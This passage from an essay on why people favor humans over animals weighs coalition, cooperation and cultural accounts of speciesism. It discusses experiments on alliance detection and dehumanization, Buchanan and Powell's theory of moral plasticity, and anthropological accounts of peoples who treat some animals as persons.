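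| Kurzban and colleagues | Shirt colors | Race | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Kurzban and colleagues, new photographs | Shirt colors | Race | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| Kurzban and colleagues | Shirt colors | Sex | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Voorspoels and colleagues | Shirt colors | Race | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Pietraszewski, soccer teams | Teams | Race | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Pietraszewski, soccer teams | Teams | Sex | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Pietraszewski, basketball teams | Teams | Race | 0.75 | 0.49 |
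| Pietraszewski, basketball teams | Teams | Sex | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Pietraszewski, colors visible during recall | Teams | Race | 0.75 | −0.07 |
| Pietraszewski, colors visible during recall | Teams | Sex | 0.80 | 0.62 |

In the version where sorting by race vanished, students could still see the shirt colors during the memory test. This let them match sentences to shirts, which probably exaggerated the effect of the teams. Pietraszewski included this version to measure that problem, and thinks the true effect lies between its result and those of the other two versions.

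People sort others by alliance even when the teams aren't enemies. Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby (2014), in *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, replaced the quarreling players with members of two charities having a friendly conversation about their work. Although everyone wore gray, students still sorted the speakers by charity. They also sorted less by race, in some cases not at all, but sorted by sex as much as before. The case for an alliance detector therefore doesn't depend on how violent prehistory was.

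These experiments measure whom people confuse with whom, and someone can notice a stranger's race without treating the stranger worse. To explain speciesism with these results, one also has to show that people treat the human species as a group of this kind and favor it for that reason.

### Jaquet's argument that speciesism is tribalism

Jaquet makes the most explicit case for the coalition account. Following the philosopher Édouard Machery, Jaquet describes tribalism as a three-step process. People detect which groups matter in their surroundings, use visible markers to decide who belongs to which, then favor their own group and come to believe that its members deserve more. Jaquet argues that people go through the same steps with animals, and infers that the belief in human priority is unjustified.

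Jaquet holds that tribalism has a large influence on speciesist beliefs but allows that people might hold them without it, since their wish to feel comfortable about eating meat also plays a part. Jaquet also distinguishes tribalism from favoritism toward family and friends, which other evolved mechanisms would explain. Tribalism's function is to help people cooperate with strangers in a large group.

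*Detecting the group.* People everywhere seem to draw a sharp line between humans and animals, and Jaquet notes that young children in many cultures deny that humans are animals. Jaquet also quotes the philosopher T. J. Kasperbauer, who says that infants seem to recognize animals as a broad class before they tell species apart.

Jaquet cites six studies by Tendayi Viki and colleagues (2006) as evidence that people regard animals as an out-group. In one of them, British participants received two sheets, one listing typically English names, such as Edward and Mary, and the other listing French names, such as Armand and Yvette. Each sheet also had a mixture of human words, such as "person" and "citizen", and animal words, such as "pet" and "wild". Participants drew a line from each name to the word that suited it best, and they linked French names to animal words more often than they did English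 names.

The name-matching result is weaker evidence than Jaquet suggests. It shows that British people associate the French with animals, but not that they think of animals as a rival nation. Some of the effect may come from particular words, since a British person could easily find "citizen" a better fit for a fellow Briton. And if animal words are mostly unflattering, anyone who dislikes the French will match those words with French names. Hodson and Dhont (2023), in *An integrated psychology of (animalistic) dehumanization requires a focus on human-animal relations*, argue that calling someone an animal is insulting because people already look down on animals. If that's right, the result depends on animals' low status and can't explain it.

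Humans are easy to recognize because they walk upright, talk and wear clothes, and Jaquet points out that nobody ever meets a creature that might or might not be human. Jaquet takes this ease of sorting as a sign that species fits the tribal pattern, but it could equally be a sign that alliance detection isn't involved. People need an alliance detector because a stranger's loyalties are hard to see and can change, whereas an animal's species is obvious and permanent.

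The reasoning of Kurzban and colleagues about race further weakens the coalition account. They argued that selection could not have produced a mechanism for noticing race because our ancestors hardly ever met people of other races. But those ancestors met animals every day, and it was vital to tell a person from a leopard or a deer. Selection could easily have produced a separate mechanism for that, as it probably did for noticing sex. People would then notice species whether or not it predicted alliances, and the coalition account would still have to explain why they treat their own species as a team.

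People who accept more speciesist claims also tend to accept more racist, sexist and homophobic ones. Jaquet uses this finding as evidence for the coalition account, since we would expect it if all these attitudes came from a general tendency to favor one's own group. The fact that people favor humans can't itself be evidence for the account, because it is what the account is supposed to explain.

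Hodson and Dhont interpret the link differently. In their model, people first come to see humans as separate from animals and superior to them. Comparing other people to animals then becomes a way to degrade them, which increases prejudice against human groups. On this account, speciesism helps cause racism, and the two needn't both come from tribalism. Their model leaves largely open where the belief in human superiority comes from, and children could learn it. The correlation is consistent with both explanations.

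### Kasperbauer's variant: animals as a threat

In *Subhuman* (2018), Kasperbauer argues that people put animals in an out-group because animals threaten them. Some of the threat is physical, since animals have eaten our ancestors and given them diseases. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kasperbauer thinks the threat is also psychological, because animals remind us that we will die and make us question whether we are special.

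People supposedly manage this threat through *infrahumanization*, treating others as slightly less than fully human by denying them certain human qualities. This places animals at or beyond the edge of the in-group, where they threaten our self-image less. Kasperbauer doesn't think people's attitudes to animals are purely negative, since keeping pets and livestock also benefited our ancestors. Some animals come very close to full membership in the in-group. Many families, for example, treat a dog as one of their own but hesitate to let it sleep in the bed.

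The threat account explains how animals can be an out-group without competing with us as a rival tribe would. But it's hard to see why natural selection would favor protecting our self-image. Ancestors who felt uneasy about resembling monkeys would have had to leave fewer descendants as a result, and it isn't obvious why they would. The reviewer found the discussion fascinating but the overall picture unconvincing, and warned that readers may have to work out for themselves how some of the studies support Kasperbauer's conclusions.

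Direct evidence is also limited. Hodson and Dhont describe research in which reminders of death led people to see their own group as more human. The researchers explained this as an escape from feeling like a mere creature, but they didn't measure what participants thought about animals.

The threat account also seems to get the ranking of animals wrong. A chimpanzee challenges human uniqueness much more than a lamprey does, so on this account people should be most eager to distance themselves from chimpanzees. Yet in the European photograph survey, people felt more compassion for species closer to humans. Kasperbauer agrees that people prefer apes to armadillos because apes resemble humans more. For the threat account to hold, resemblance would have to both threaten and attract people, with the attraction usually stronger.

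### Do people see out-groups as less human?

Both Jaquet and Kasperbauer rely on the idea that people see out-groups as less than human. In Jaquet's version, people dehumanize foreigners and animals in the same way, by denying them refined feelings and higher thought. The best-known evidence comes from studies in which people attributed emotions they consider uniquely human, such as hope and remorse, more to their own group than to others. They didn't do this with feelings they think animals share, such as fear and happiness. Because remorse is unpleasant, researchers concluded that people weren't just flattering their own group.

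Enock, Tipper and Over (2021), in *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution*, identified a flaw in this reasoning. Remorse feels bad, but it is decent to feel it after doing wrong, so people who deny that criminals feel remorse may just be saying that criminals are bad people. Earlier studies had left out emotions that are both uniquely human and nasty toward others, such as contempt and schadenfreude, which is pleasure at someone else's misfortune.

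The researchers ran 13 preregistered experiments with 1,690 participants, 130 in each. In the first six, which used the traditional kinds of emotion, participants compared their own group with Muslims, criminals, child molesters, opponents of vaccination, people who ignored social distancing rules during the pandemic, or people who deny climate change. The old result partly reappeared, in that participants thought some of these out-groups felt less of the uniquely human emotions, both pleasant and unpleasant. But they also thought these out-groups felt less of some emotions that animals share.

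In the next six experiments, the researchers used the same out-groups but replaced the unpleasant emotions with antisocial ones. The uniquely human emotions were now nostalgia, optimism, humility and hope on the kind side, and arrogance, schadenfreude, contempt and scorn on the unkind side. People attributed less of the kind emotions to out-groups but more of the unkind ones. If they had been denying out-groups human feelings, they should have attributed less of both, so they evidently see out-groups as worse rather than less human. The final experiment found the same pattern with minimal groups, whose members had no history of conflict and no stereotypes about each other.

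One measure did point toward dehumanization. Participants placed each group on a scale illustrated with the "ascent of man" picture, which runs from an ape-like figure to a modern human. They put out-groups lower than their own group in all 13 experiments, even with minimal groups. The difference was small for Muslims and criminals and much larger for child molesters. People who despise child molesters may rate them low on any scale, but the result does show that people will put a group they dislike closer to the apes when a researcher gives them a scale for doing so.

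This is a serious problem for Kasperbauer, whose account depends on infrahumanization. It is less serious for Jaquet, who can drop the claim about dehumanization and still say that people favor humans as a group. But it also reveals a difference between animals and human out-groups. People suspect their human rivals of arrogance and contempt, while they don't usually suspect a pig of either. When they underestimate a pig, they assume it has little mental life, which looks more like indifference than hostility.

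### Humanity as a team

Animals are an odd out-group in other ways too. They have never formed an alliance against humanity, and a wolf has no more in common with a sheep than with a human. "Animals" here just means every creature that isn't human. Defenders of the coalition account can reply that the charities in the friendly version of the experiment weren't enemies either, and that minimal groups had done nothing together before the experimenter named them. This is a reasonable reply, but the outsiders in those experiments were all people, who could later become partners or rivals in a sense that most animals can't.

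People also don't seem to compete with animals the way participants in the minimal-group experiments competed with each other. The equivalent would be giving humans less just to keep them further ahead of animals. But when Kahane and Caviola's participants divided money between a human charity and an animal charity, they gave the animal charity nearly a third, which doesn't look like an attempt to keep animals behind.

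The results for invented aliens in the *Humans first* experiments are perhaps the hardest for the coalition account to explain. Participants chose the human far more often over a monkey than over an alien, even when typical aliens had minds like a monkey's. If the preference came from team loyalty, it should have been at least as strong over aliens, because an alien civilization is a far more plausible rival alliance than a troop of monkeys. Team loyalty may account for some of the preference, but something else must count further against monkeys.

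Humanity is also an odd in-group because it is so large. Tooby and Cosmides say that ancestral coalitions ranged from two people to, rarely, hundreds. Jaquet describes tribes of a few thousand, which go back at least 50,000 years. Humanity now numbers eight billion and has rarely if ever acted as one coalition. For most of prehistory, the outsiders who mattered most were other humans. A mechanism that evolved in those conditions might well have led people to care more about their own goats than about a neighboring band of humans.

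The most plausible version of the account therefore treats favoritism toward humans as a by-product. On this view, people draw the line between "us" and "them" wherever the situation makes a difference stand out, and have no special loyalty to humanity. Pietraszewski and colleagues retell a newspaper story about a group of black and Latino boys in New York after the attacks of September 11, 2001. One had thought of himself as "just black" but now felt more American than ever. Similarly, people who hardly ever think of themselves as humans may do so when they have to choose between a human and a pig.

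This makes sense, but it also makes the account hard to refute, because almost any preference could come from whichever line between groups stood out. To be convincing, the account needs evidence that people's preferences shift when their alliances do.

### When an animal is on your side

If people sort others by alliance, a dog should sometimes count as one of us when a human stranger does not, because dogs guard houses, help with hunting and take their owner's side against intruders. In *Choosing Between the Emotional Dog and the Rational Pal*, Topolski and colleagues (2013) asked people to imagine that a bus was about to hit a pet and a person, and that they could save only one. The person might be a foreign tourist, a stranger from their hometown, a distant cousin, a best friend or a sibling. About 40 percent would save their own pet over the tourist. Far fewer would save it over a close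 friend or relative, and people were much less willing to save someone else's pet.

A belief that any human matters more than any animal can't explain why some people chose their pet. They put a particular relationship ahead of species when the human was about as socially distant from them as a person can be. Most people still saved the tourist. Seeing an animal as part of the in-group seems to greatly reduce the species discount for some people without removing it for most.

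The result fits the coalition account well, but a misfiring parental instinct would also lead owners to save a pet, since they often treat it like a child. Tooby and Cosmides see friendship as partly an alliance, and suggest measuring its closeness by how strongly someone favors one person over another when their interests conflict. The runaway bus creates such a conflict, but it can't show whether the owner is treating the pet as an ally or as a child.

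It would help to compare animals that are useful partners with animals that are merely lovable. A shepherd may depend on a bad-tempered dog that nobody wants to cuddle, while a kitten is lovable but does no useful work. The shepherd should go to greater lengths for the dog if alliance is what matters, and for the kitten if it's parental feeling.

### Where the coalition and kin accounts disagree

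If people respond to resemblance, their concern should decline gradually from chimpanzees to fish, with no special break between humans and apes. If they respond to group membership, their concern should drop sharply between humans and all other animals. The photograph survey showed no such drop, but direct choices between a human and a monkey did. Perhaps a direct choice makes people think of themselves as humans in a way that a long series of wildlife photographs doesn't.

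If the coalition account is right, people should favor humans more strongly when they hear that "a human and an animal" are in danger than when they hear that Hugh and Kate are. A threat to all of humanity, such as an invasion from space, should also make people care more about distant strangers, at least for a while. On the kin account, neither the wording nor the threat should make much difference, because neither makes anyone more closely related or look more human.

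It would also help to know whether people who are more loyal to their relatives are also more loyal to groups. The Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA008*, a cross-cultural project, sets out to compare people's bias toward a randomly assigned group with their bias toward a first cousin and toward a fellow national. If the people who most favor their cousins aren't especially loyal to randomly assigned groups, that would suggest kinship and coalitions involve separate mechanisms, as Jaquet assumes. The comparison doesn't include animals, so it couldn't show which mechanism leads people to favor humans.

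The kin and coalition accounts differ most about human enemies. An enemy soldier looks as human as anyone else and is as closely related to us as any other foreigner, so the kin account predicts that war won't affect how we rank the soldier against a dog. The coalition account predicts a large effect, so soldiers might risk their lives for their unit's dog but not for a wounded enemy.

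## The cooperation account: animals excluded because they could not bargain

A wounded enemy soldier can surrender, promise to stop fighting or trade information for his life. A pig can't, and according to the cooperation account that is why people left pigs out of morality. On this view, moral rules developed among individuals who could help and punish one another and keep agreements, and animals were never among them. People see pigs as something to use rather than as enemies, because no pig has ever been able to punish people for using it.

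In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell describe this account in detail but argue that it can't explain the way many people now think about animals. They propose instead that human morality is flexible and becomes more or less inclusive depending on the conditions people live in.

### How cooperation could have produced morality

Most theorists who think natural selection shaped morality tell a similar story. Around 400,000 years ago, early humans began to hunt mammoths, giant buffaloes and other dangerous animals with wooden spears. Nobody could do this alone, and nobody would join in if the strongest man took all the meat, as a dominant chimpanzee might. Bands that divided the kill fairly and punished bullies and cheats ate better and grew larger, so selection favored the attitudes that held them together.

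Agreements are central to the psychologist Michael Tomasello's version of this account. As Luco (2021) explains in *The Cultural Evolution of Extended Benevolence*, Tomasello thinks early hunting partners made "joint commitments". Each pledged to do their part and share the gains fairly, and accepted that a partner who broke the pledge deserved punishment. By about 150,000 years ago people were forming tribes of thousands, and shared norms extended these expectations to tribe members who had never met.

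The simplest version of the logic resembles Hamilton's rule, with the chance of repayment in place of relatedness. Suppose that helping someone costs a hunter *c*, that the returned favor would be worth *b* to the hunter, and that *p* is the chance of getting it. Helping pays on average when

*p* × *b* > *c*

A hunter who has already eaten might give away meat worth 1 to him and later, when he is hungry, receive meat worth 3. He gains on average if the other person returns the favor more than a third of the time. A stranger from another band might return it one time in ten, which is too seldom, but the odds would improve if the two bands began to trade. For a pig, the chance of return, *p*, is 0, so the hunter would lose by giving, however large the returned benefit, *b*, might be. This calculation leaves out punishment and reputation, which probably mattered too, but a pig can't punish anyone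 or tell others who treated it badly.

Buchanan and Powell call the resulting morality "strategic". Under it, an individual has moral standing (counts morally at all) only if they can contribute to a group's cooperation or disrupt it. Being useful isn't enough. An ox does a lot of work for a farm, but it can't bargain for better treatment by refusing to work, because the farmer can force it with a yoke and a whip. The farmer has good reason to keep the ox healthy, but not to give it a say in how it is treated.

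Sparing animals would also have left early humans without the meat, skins and bones they needed. Later groups needed animals to carry loads as well. Buchanan and Powell argue that a group treating animals as having moral worth would have left fewer descendants than its rivals, especially once people lived by herding.

Nobody has measured how much people would have lost by caring about animals, and the loss would have depended on the kind of concern. A band that refused to kill deer might have starved, while one that took care to kill them quickly would have lost very little. A herder who kept his goats calm and well fed might even have benefited. So selection could have favored giving much less weight to an animal's interest in staying alive without favoring indifference to its pain.

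### How its predictions differ from those of the coalition account

In the coalition account, people divide the world into "us" and "them", while in the cooperation account they divide it into possible partners and everything else. These divisions differ because a foreigner can be a partner and a helpless member of one's own group is not one.

| Individual | Coalition account | Cooperation account |
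|---|---|---|
| Enemy soldier | Hostility, greatest in wartime | Restraint if both sides can retaliate |
| Pig | Low priority, as an outsider | Indifference beyond its usefulness |
| Human who can't keep agreements | Full concern, as a group member | Little concern |
| Intelligent alien | Suspicion, as a possible rival | Concern, as a possible partner |
| Guard dog too old to work | Continued loyalty | Concern ends with its usefulness |

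The cooperation account better explains how people treat pigs, since most of that treatment comes from wanting their meat. It also doesn't depend on prehistory having been violent. Many theorists think that war between bands drove the evolution of morality, but Buchanan and Powell acknowledge that the physical evidence is thin. For example, there are no cave paintings of battles or skeletons with embedded spear points from the relevant period.

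Severely impaired humans are much harder for the cooperation account to explain. Most participants in the *Humans first* experiments chose to save a severely impaired human before a chimpanzee with the same abilities, and people judge killing patients in a vegetative state to be worse than killing puppies. None of these humans could keep an agreement or return a favor. If morality were strictly strategic, people would abandon them, and also old guard dogs, which many owners look after until the dogs die.

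Defenders of the cooperation account, like defenders of the kin and coalition accounts, can argue that favoring all humans is a by-product. Only humans have ever made promises, so a mind looking for possible partners might have learned to treat a human face as a sign of one, even when a particular human can't promise anything. But then people should also care whether an alien belongs to a species that can keep agreements. In the study of the invented Atlans, the intelligence of typical members of the species made no significant difference. The cooperation account therefore explains why animals could not enter the moral community better than it explains why every human belongs to it.

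### The evoconservative argument

Some writers conclude from this evolutionary history that human concern can't expand much further. Buchanan and Powell call them "evoconservatives". The philosopher Stephen Asma thinks moral emotions "cannot stretch indefinitely to cover the massive domain of strangers and nonhuman animals", because these emotions evolved to serve small communities of family and friends. In a 2001 debate with Peter Singer, the American judge Richard Posner also appealed to evolution when he defended treating animals differently because of their species.

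The argument starts from the idea that human nature limits which moralities people can live by. Evolution produced that nature and favored moralities that serve one's own group. If culture can do little to change these dispositions, a morality that includes everyone is unrealistic.

Evoconservatives are often vague about what their view implies. Buchanan and Powell distinguish four possible claims: inclusive moralities are only aspirations that people won't act on; they won't last; they have already expanded about as far as they can; or any further expansion will meet resistance. They largely accept the last claim but point out that it doesn't show that any particular reform will fail. It is a reason for caution, but caution is sensible in almost any reform.

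The argument infers that a trait is hard to change because it evolved, but evolved traits can be flexible. It also conflates what people feel with what they do. People can obey a law about the size of hens' cages without feeling any affection for hens. Strict limits on concern would also rule out caring about most humans, yet citizens of modern states pay taxes to support millions of people they will never meet.

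### The inclusivist anomaly

People make sacrifices for those who can't repay them or retaliate, which nobody would do if morality were purely strategic. Buchanan and Powell call this the "inclusivist anomaly". They give four examples of beliefs that many people now hold: that animals count morally, that moral rules apply to everyone regardless of race or sex, that all humans have rights, and that people who can contribute nothing still have a claim on others.

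Animals are the clearest example because they can't organize or rebel. Yet developed countries widely ban blood sports, and some have ended research on great apes. Buchanan and Powell also point to spending on reducing animals' fear and pain at slaughter. They infer that many people see cruelty as a wrong done to the animal itself, since the laws cost money and bring their supporters no obvious benefit. Luco adds that in 2000 an Indian court described circus animals as "beings entitled to a dignified existence", and in 2015 an Argentinian court declared that an orangutan named Sandra had basic rights.

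Most voters give up nothing when dogfights are banned, because they never wanted to attend one. They give up more under a humane slaughter law, but it regulates only how animals are killed and still allows the killing. These laws show that *w*, the weight people give to an animal's interest in the species discount, is above 0, but not that it is close to 1. They therefore refute the view that evolution confines moral concern to partners, but they are consistent with the view that evolution produced a large discount that is hard to change.

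Buchanan and Powell consider several ways to explain the anomaly with ordinary evolutionary theory. Kindness to animals might be a burdensome display that attracts mates, like a peacock's tail, but they know of no evidence that it improves anyone's chances of mating enough to spread this way. It might instead be a by-product of sympathy or of a liking for consistency. They object that humans had these capacities for at least tens of thousands of years before concern for animals became common, so a by-product should have appeared much sooner.

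Buchanan and Powell allow that a by-product can appear late if something in the environment has to change first, but they say that nobody has identified such a change for inclusive morality. This is a little odd, because they name several in their own theory, including physical security, wealth and literacy. Someone could reasonably argue that old human sympathies produce concern for animals under those conditions. Buchanan and Powell would reply that the old sympathies don't explain why some people with the same evolved psychology developed this concern and others didn't.

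They also reject the idea that modern media have simply triggered an old empathy response by showing people suffering up close. In the Rwandan genocide, neighbors with machetes killed many victims at arm's length, so closeness to suffering doesn't reliably produce sympathy. The same is true of animals, since people who slaughter pigs for a living are closer to them than almost anyone.

Buchanan and Powell think any good explanation of why moral concern widens must include what they call "open-ended normativity", people's capacity to examine the rules they follow, find them inconsistent or arbitrary, and change them, even when this reduces their own reproductive success. Darwin similarly wrote that reason would lead people to extend their sympathies from the tribe to the nation and then to all peoples. Singer also thinks reasoning widens moral concern. But people have long been able to reason,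 and they have also used reasoning to defend slavery, so Buchanan and Powell want to know under what conditions it leads people to extend moral concern to more individuals.

### Adaptive plasticity

Buchanan and Powell compare hostility to outsiders to the armor of water fleas. Some species of water flea grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water while they are developing. The armor protects them but slows them down and uses energy, so growing it only in dangerous water works better than always or never growing it. Buchanan and Powell propose that hostility to outsiders likewise develops when people grow up with signs of threat from other groups, such as infectious disease, violence and competition for scarce resources, and weakens when those signs are absent.

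Selection could have favored this flexibility only if openness to outsiders was sometimes advantageous. Buchanan and Powell argue that it was, because early humans traded over long distances, married into other groups and formed alliances. They compare the mechanism to a dial, since moralities can be more or less inclusive. In *Buchanan & Powell, 'The Evolution of Moral Progress'*, Brownstein and Kelly (2019) say the theory is arguably the most persuasive naturalistic account of moral progress so far.

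Much of the evidence is about how humans treat other humans. Across cultures, bias toward the in-group is stronger where there is more infectious disease. In one set of experiments, a person divided a sum of money with a stranger, who could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People from societies with developed markets made much fairer offers than people from societies without them. Buchanan and Powell count this as support for plasticity, but it could equally reflect ordinary learning, since people who trade with strangers every day learn that fairness benefits them. Buchanan and Powell also admit that nobody knows how signs of threat would produce the moral response during development.

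They conclude that inclusive morality is a "luxury good" that spreads widely only where people are fairly safe and prosperous. It can shrink again if hard times return, or if people come to believe they have. Concern for animals is one of their examples. Laws protecting animals arrived mostly in rich, secure societies, where campaigners could show people films of factory farms and scientific evidence that animals feel pain.

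### What would switch on concern for animals?

The theory explains attitudes toward pigs less well than attitudes toward foreigners. A foreigner might carry an unfamiliar disease, steal food or lead a raid, so it makes sense for hostility to depend on how dangerous foreigners seem. But people aren't usually hostile to pigs, and feeling safer from rival tribes gives them no new reason to care about pigs. People in rich, safe countries generally eat more meat than people in poor, dangerous ones, so if security does lead people to care about more than their own group, it has helped foreigners far more than pigs.

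The history of vegetarianism is also hard to reconcile with this account. Jains, Hindus and Buddhists practiced it long before any society was rich by modern standards. Buchanan and Powell reply that this may not show concern for the animals, since believers avoided meat to escape the cycle of rebirth. Even if many believers had that motive, their communities survived after giving up meat, so a society doesn't need modern wealth to give it up.

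Security might still help animals indirectly. Buchanan and Powell note that the attitudes associated with excluding outsiders go along with dogmatism and a fear of uncertainty. People who feel threatened may be less willing to question their moral beliefs, including their beliefs about pigs. If so, concern for animals should fall during wars and economic crises, even though animals did not cause them. The evidence Buchanan and Powell cite on economic downturns shows rises in racism and xenophobia but does not cover attitudes toward animals.

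One cue that seems more promising is how much people depend on using animals. If concern for animals meant giving up meat and hides that people needed, it should grow when they have other food, clothing and sources of power. This fits the cooperation account's emphasis on what people lose by showing concern, but it needn't involve an evolved developmental switch. People could be more willing to act on their sympathies when they have less to lose. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could study adults who moved from farms to cities. These adults should still think like farmers if a switch was set in childhood, but their attitudes should change soon after the move if they are responding to what they would lose now.

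Danger from the animals themselves is another possible cue. It might explain why people who never meet wolves like them more than shepherds do, but it doesn't explain why people treat pigs so much worse than dogs, even though dogs can also be dangerous.

Powell, Mikhalevich and Buchanan (2021) argue in *How the Moral Community Evolves* that humans evolved to give lower moral standing to beings that disgust or frighten them, and to those that seem dissimilar, unattractive, hard to tell apart or unlikely to cooperate in return. The inability to bargain is only one of these traits, and several others also count against a broiler chicken, which lives in a shed with thousands of birds that look just like it. A pet hen can't keep agreements any better than a broiler can, but people can recognize her and get to know her.

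These biases could also distort judgments of mental capacity. Powell and colleagues argue that the biases have influenced scientific and philosophical research on animal minds. If disgust makes people underestimate what a rat can feel, then some of the favoritism that appears to rest on mental capacity is due to bias.

Moral plasticity toward animals also needs a reason to have evolved. Openness to strangers sometimes brought early humans trade goods and allies, but kindness to deer brought them nothing. Dogs and livestock are exceptions, since caring for them can benefit their owners, but people domesticated them late in human evolution. Wide concern for animals is therefore more likely to be a by-product of other flexible capacities than an adaptation in its own right. This is compatible with Buchanan and Powell's case against the evoconservatives, which requires only that moral responses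 be flexible, whether or not the flexibility is itself an adaptation.

### Kitcher: domestication enlarged the group

The philosopher Philip Kitcher tries to include animals in morality while still holding that morality serves cooperation. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he argues that ethics arose to remedy "altruism failures", cases where people living together failed to respond to one another's needs and so came into conflict. Buchanan and Powell take this view to mean that moral progress comes from bringing more partners into the cooperating group. Kitcher recognizes that animals are a problem for this view, and suggests that domestication created a larger society that includes them, so that humans came to endorse their interests.

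Buchanan and Powell answer that this suggestion shows how closely Kitcher's theory ties morality to cooperative groups. They also point out that animals lack strategic capacities and that humans still benefit from exploiting them without restraint. Buchanan had already argued in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical* (2012) that Kitcher's model is too limited to explain the moral progress that has occurred.

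Another problem for Kitcher is which animals people have protected. Chickens and pigs have lived in human society for thousands of years and supply much of its food, yet people confine and kill them in enormous numbers. Great apes have never belonged to that society, but some countries have removed them from laboratories altogether. Domestication seems to have helped dogs, which work with people and share their homes. But for most farm animals, joining the "cooperating society" meant that humans controlled when they bred and died.

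### Luco: how concern for animals spreads

Luco thinks that Buchanan and Powell give up on evolutionary explanations too soon, and turns to *cultural* evolution, in which some ideas and habits spread more than others as people learn from one another. Because of evolved biases, people tend to copy what is common, what successful or prestigious people do, and ideas whose content appeals to them.

Luco concedes that helping animals would have brought our ancestors almost no reproductive benefit. But an adaptation can lead people to adopt habits that aren't adaptive. Copying successful people was probably useful in the past, and it now leads many people to imitate professionals who have few children. Similarly, sympathy and the tendency to follow norms could have evolved for cooperation within a tribe and later spread rules that protect animals.

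In nineteenth-century Europe, pet owners championed laws against animal cruelty. People had kept pets long before then, so Luco adds a second factor from the sociologists James Jasper and Dorothy Nelkin. As Europeans moved to towns, fewer plowed with animals or slaughtered them, and more knew animals mainly as companions. A study of Scottish schoolchildren found that those more attached to their pets were also more concerned about farm and wild animals. The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks rules against cruelty then had an advantage over other rules, because watching animals suffer upsets people and the rules spare them this.

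Nichols's idea predicts more than Luco draws from it. If people adopt rules to avoid distress, they should act first against cruelty they can see, such as bearbaiting or a man beating his horse in the street, and more slowly against suffering in a closed shed, where they can avoid distress by not looking. This is roughly what happened. The move to towns made people more sympathetic to animals and also put most of the killing out of their sight.

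Campaigners try to undo the second effect with photographs. Jasper's team surveyed more than 300 protesters at two animal rights demonstrations in 1988, and 72 percent rated things they had read as very important in drawing them into the movement. Much of that literature had shocking pictures, such as photographs of cats with electrodes in their heads. But a survey of protesters leaves out everyone who saw the same pictures and didn't join, so it can't show how often the pictures draw people in.

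Luco's account is better at explaining how concern for animals spreads than how it starts. A tendency to copy common beliefs can't make a rare belief common, as Buchanan and Powell point out. Luco replies that a few people will adopt a new norm when hardly anyone else has, others will follow once those few have, and so on until most people accept it. That is plausible, but someone still has to adopt the norm first, and sympathy for a pet is only part of the reason they do. A pet owner who starts to worry about pigs has also noticed that the two animals are alike, which seems close to Buchanan and Powell's capacity to question one's own rules.

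### Has anything improved?

All of this assumes that attitudes to animals have improved, and Kasperbauer isn't convinced. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one chapter of *Subhuman* challenges the evidence that people have made progress in overcoming their psychological dispositions toward animals. Another argues that moral beliefs are often poor guides to behavior, since irrelevant features of a situation and lapses of self-control strongly influence what people do. The reviewer has seen this in some students, who find the arguments for vegetarianism compelling but say they won't change because "meat tastes so good".

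If Kasperbauer is right, the anomaly is smaller than Buchanan and Powell believe. They argue that a norm can be real even if people often break it, as with the norm against lying. But liars usually hide their lies, whereas people order pork in public and expect no one to object. The comparison with lying works for cruelty to dogs, which people do hide, but not for eating pigs.

The answer also depends on what counts as progress. Pollo (2024), in *Animal Ethics and the Anthropocene*, separates conceptual progress from factual progress, a distinction that matters because of the scale of livestock farming. In Quartz's *Our treatment of animals is stalling human progress*, the research director of the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies the expansion of moral concern, accepts that the present condition of animals undercuts the story of steady improvement. The director still prefers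 to measure attitudes, arguing that they do more to drive future trends. The students who agree with the arguments but keep eating meat are a reason to doubt that claim.

People's willingness to make sacrifices for animals is probably a better measure of their concern than what they say. A law that raises the price of eggs or pork is therefore stronger evidence than a ban on dogfighting, which requires little of most voters. Under the food law, most voters pay for the welfare of animals that can never reciprocate.

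## The cultural account: human priority as a learned and historically recent belief

Defenders of the cultural account think that particular societies came to rank humans above all other animals at particular times, and that children in those societies learn the ranking from adults. If kin selection, coalitions or cooperation explained the ranking instead, people everywhere should have put humans first for a very long time, because all three are much older than farming. Defenders of the cultural account doubt that people have. Their evidence comes partly from anthropologists who have lived with peoples that regard some animals as persons, and partly from the history of how Europeans came to think otherwise.

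### What exactly is recent?

Writers who call human supremacy a recent idea can mean different things. They may mean that the *divide* is recent, and that people once saw no sharp line between humans and animals and counted some animals as persons. They may mean that the *ranking* is recent, and that people once gave animals' interests as much weight as similar human interests, or nearly as much. Or they may mean only that the *justification* is recent, and that people have always put humans first but began fairly late to explain this by saying that humans have immortal souls or that only humans can reason.

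A society can have one of these without the others. Slave owners ranked their slaves far below themselves while knowing that they were human, so a ranking doesn't need a divide between species. People also distinguish clearly between adults and babies without thinking that a baby's pain matters less. Of the three claims, only the one about ranking directly concerns the species discount, and it is the hardest to support.

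### Animals as persons

In *The perception of the environment*, the anthropologist Tim Ingold describes how the Cree of northeastern Canada understand hunting. They believe that an animal offers itself to the hunter. He eats the meat, and the animal's soul goes free and later takes on new flesh. But animals won't return to a hunter who has treated them badly. The worst offense is to kill for the sake of killing, but a hunter also offends by causing needless pain, butchering carelessly, disposing of the bones in the wrong way or keeping meat from people who need it.

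Ingold calls this relationship one of trust, meaning that the hunter depends on someone who is free to refuse. If you force a friend to help you, you show that you don't trust him, and he may stop being your friend. Hunters think of prey the same way, so they try to take what comes to them and not press for more.

The Achuar of the upper Amazon have similar beliefs. Descola (2013), in *Beyond nature and culture*, describes an Achuar man who blamed himself when a snake bit his wife. He had turned a new gun on a troop of woolly monkeys and shot too many, and he thought the spirit who protects game had taken revenge. Descola calls the Achuar animists because they think many animals have an inner life like a human's inside a different kind of body. Most educated Westerners hold a view he calls naturalism, that humans and animals have the same kind of body but very different minds.

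Among the Nayaka, hunter-gatherers in South India, whether an elephant is a person can depend on what it does. Nurit Bird-David, an anthropologist who lived with a small Nayaka community in the late 1970s, reports that one man saw an elephant walk harmlessly between the houses at night and concluded that it was a *devaru*, a kind of powerful person with whom the Nayaka have a relationship. Another man said the same of an elephant that had looked straight into his eyes. But when a third man heard a lone and dangerous elephant in the forest, he avoided it and called it just an elephant.

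The Nayaka evidently don't use species to decide who is a person. This fits the coalition account surprisingly well, because an elephant can join "us" by behaving like a neighbor. But it also means that the Nayaka don't regard most elephants as persons most of the time.

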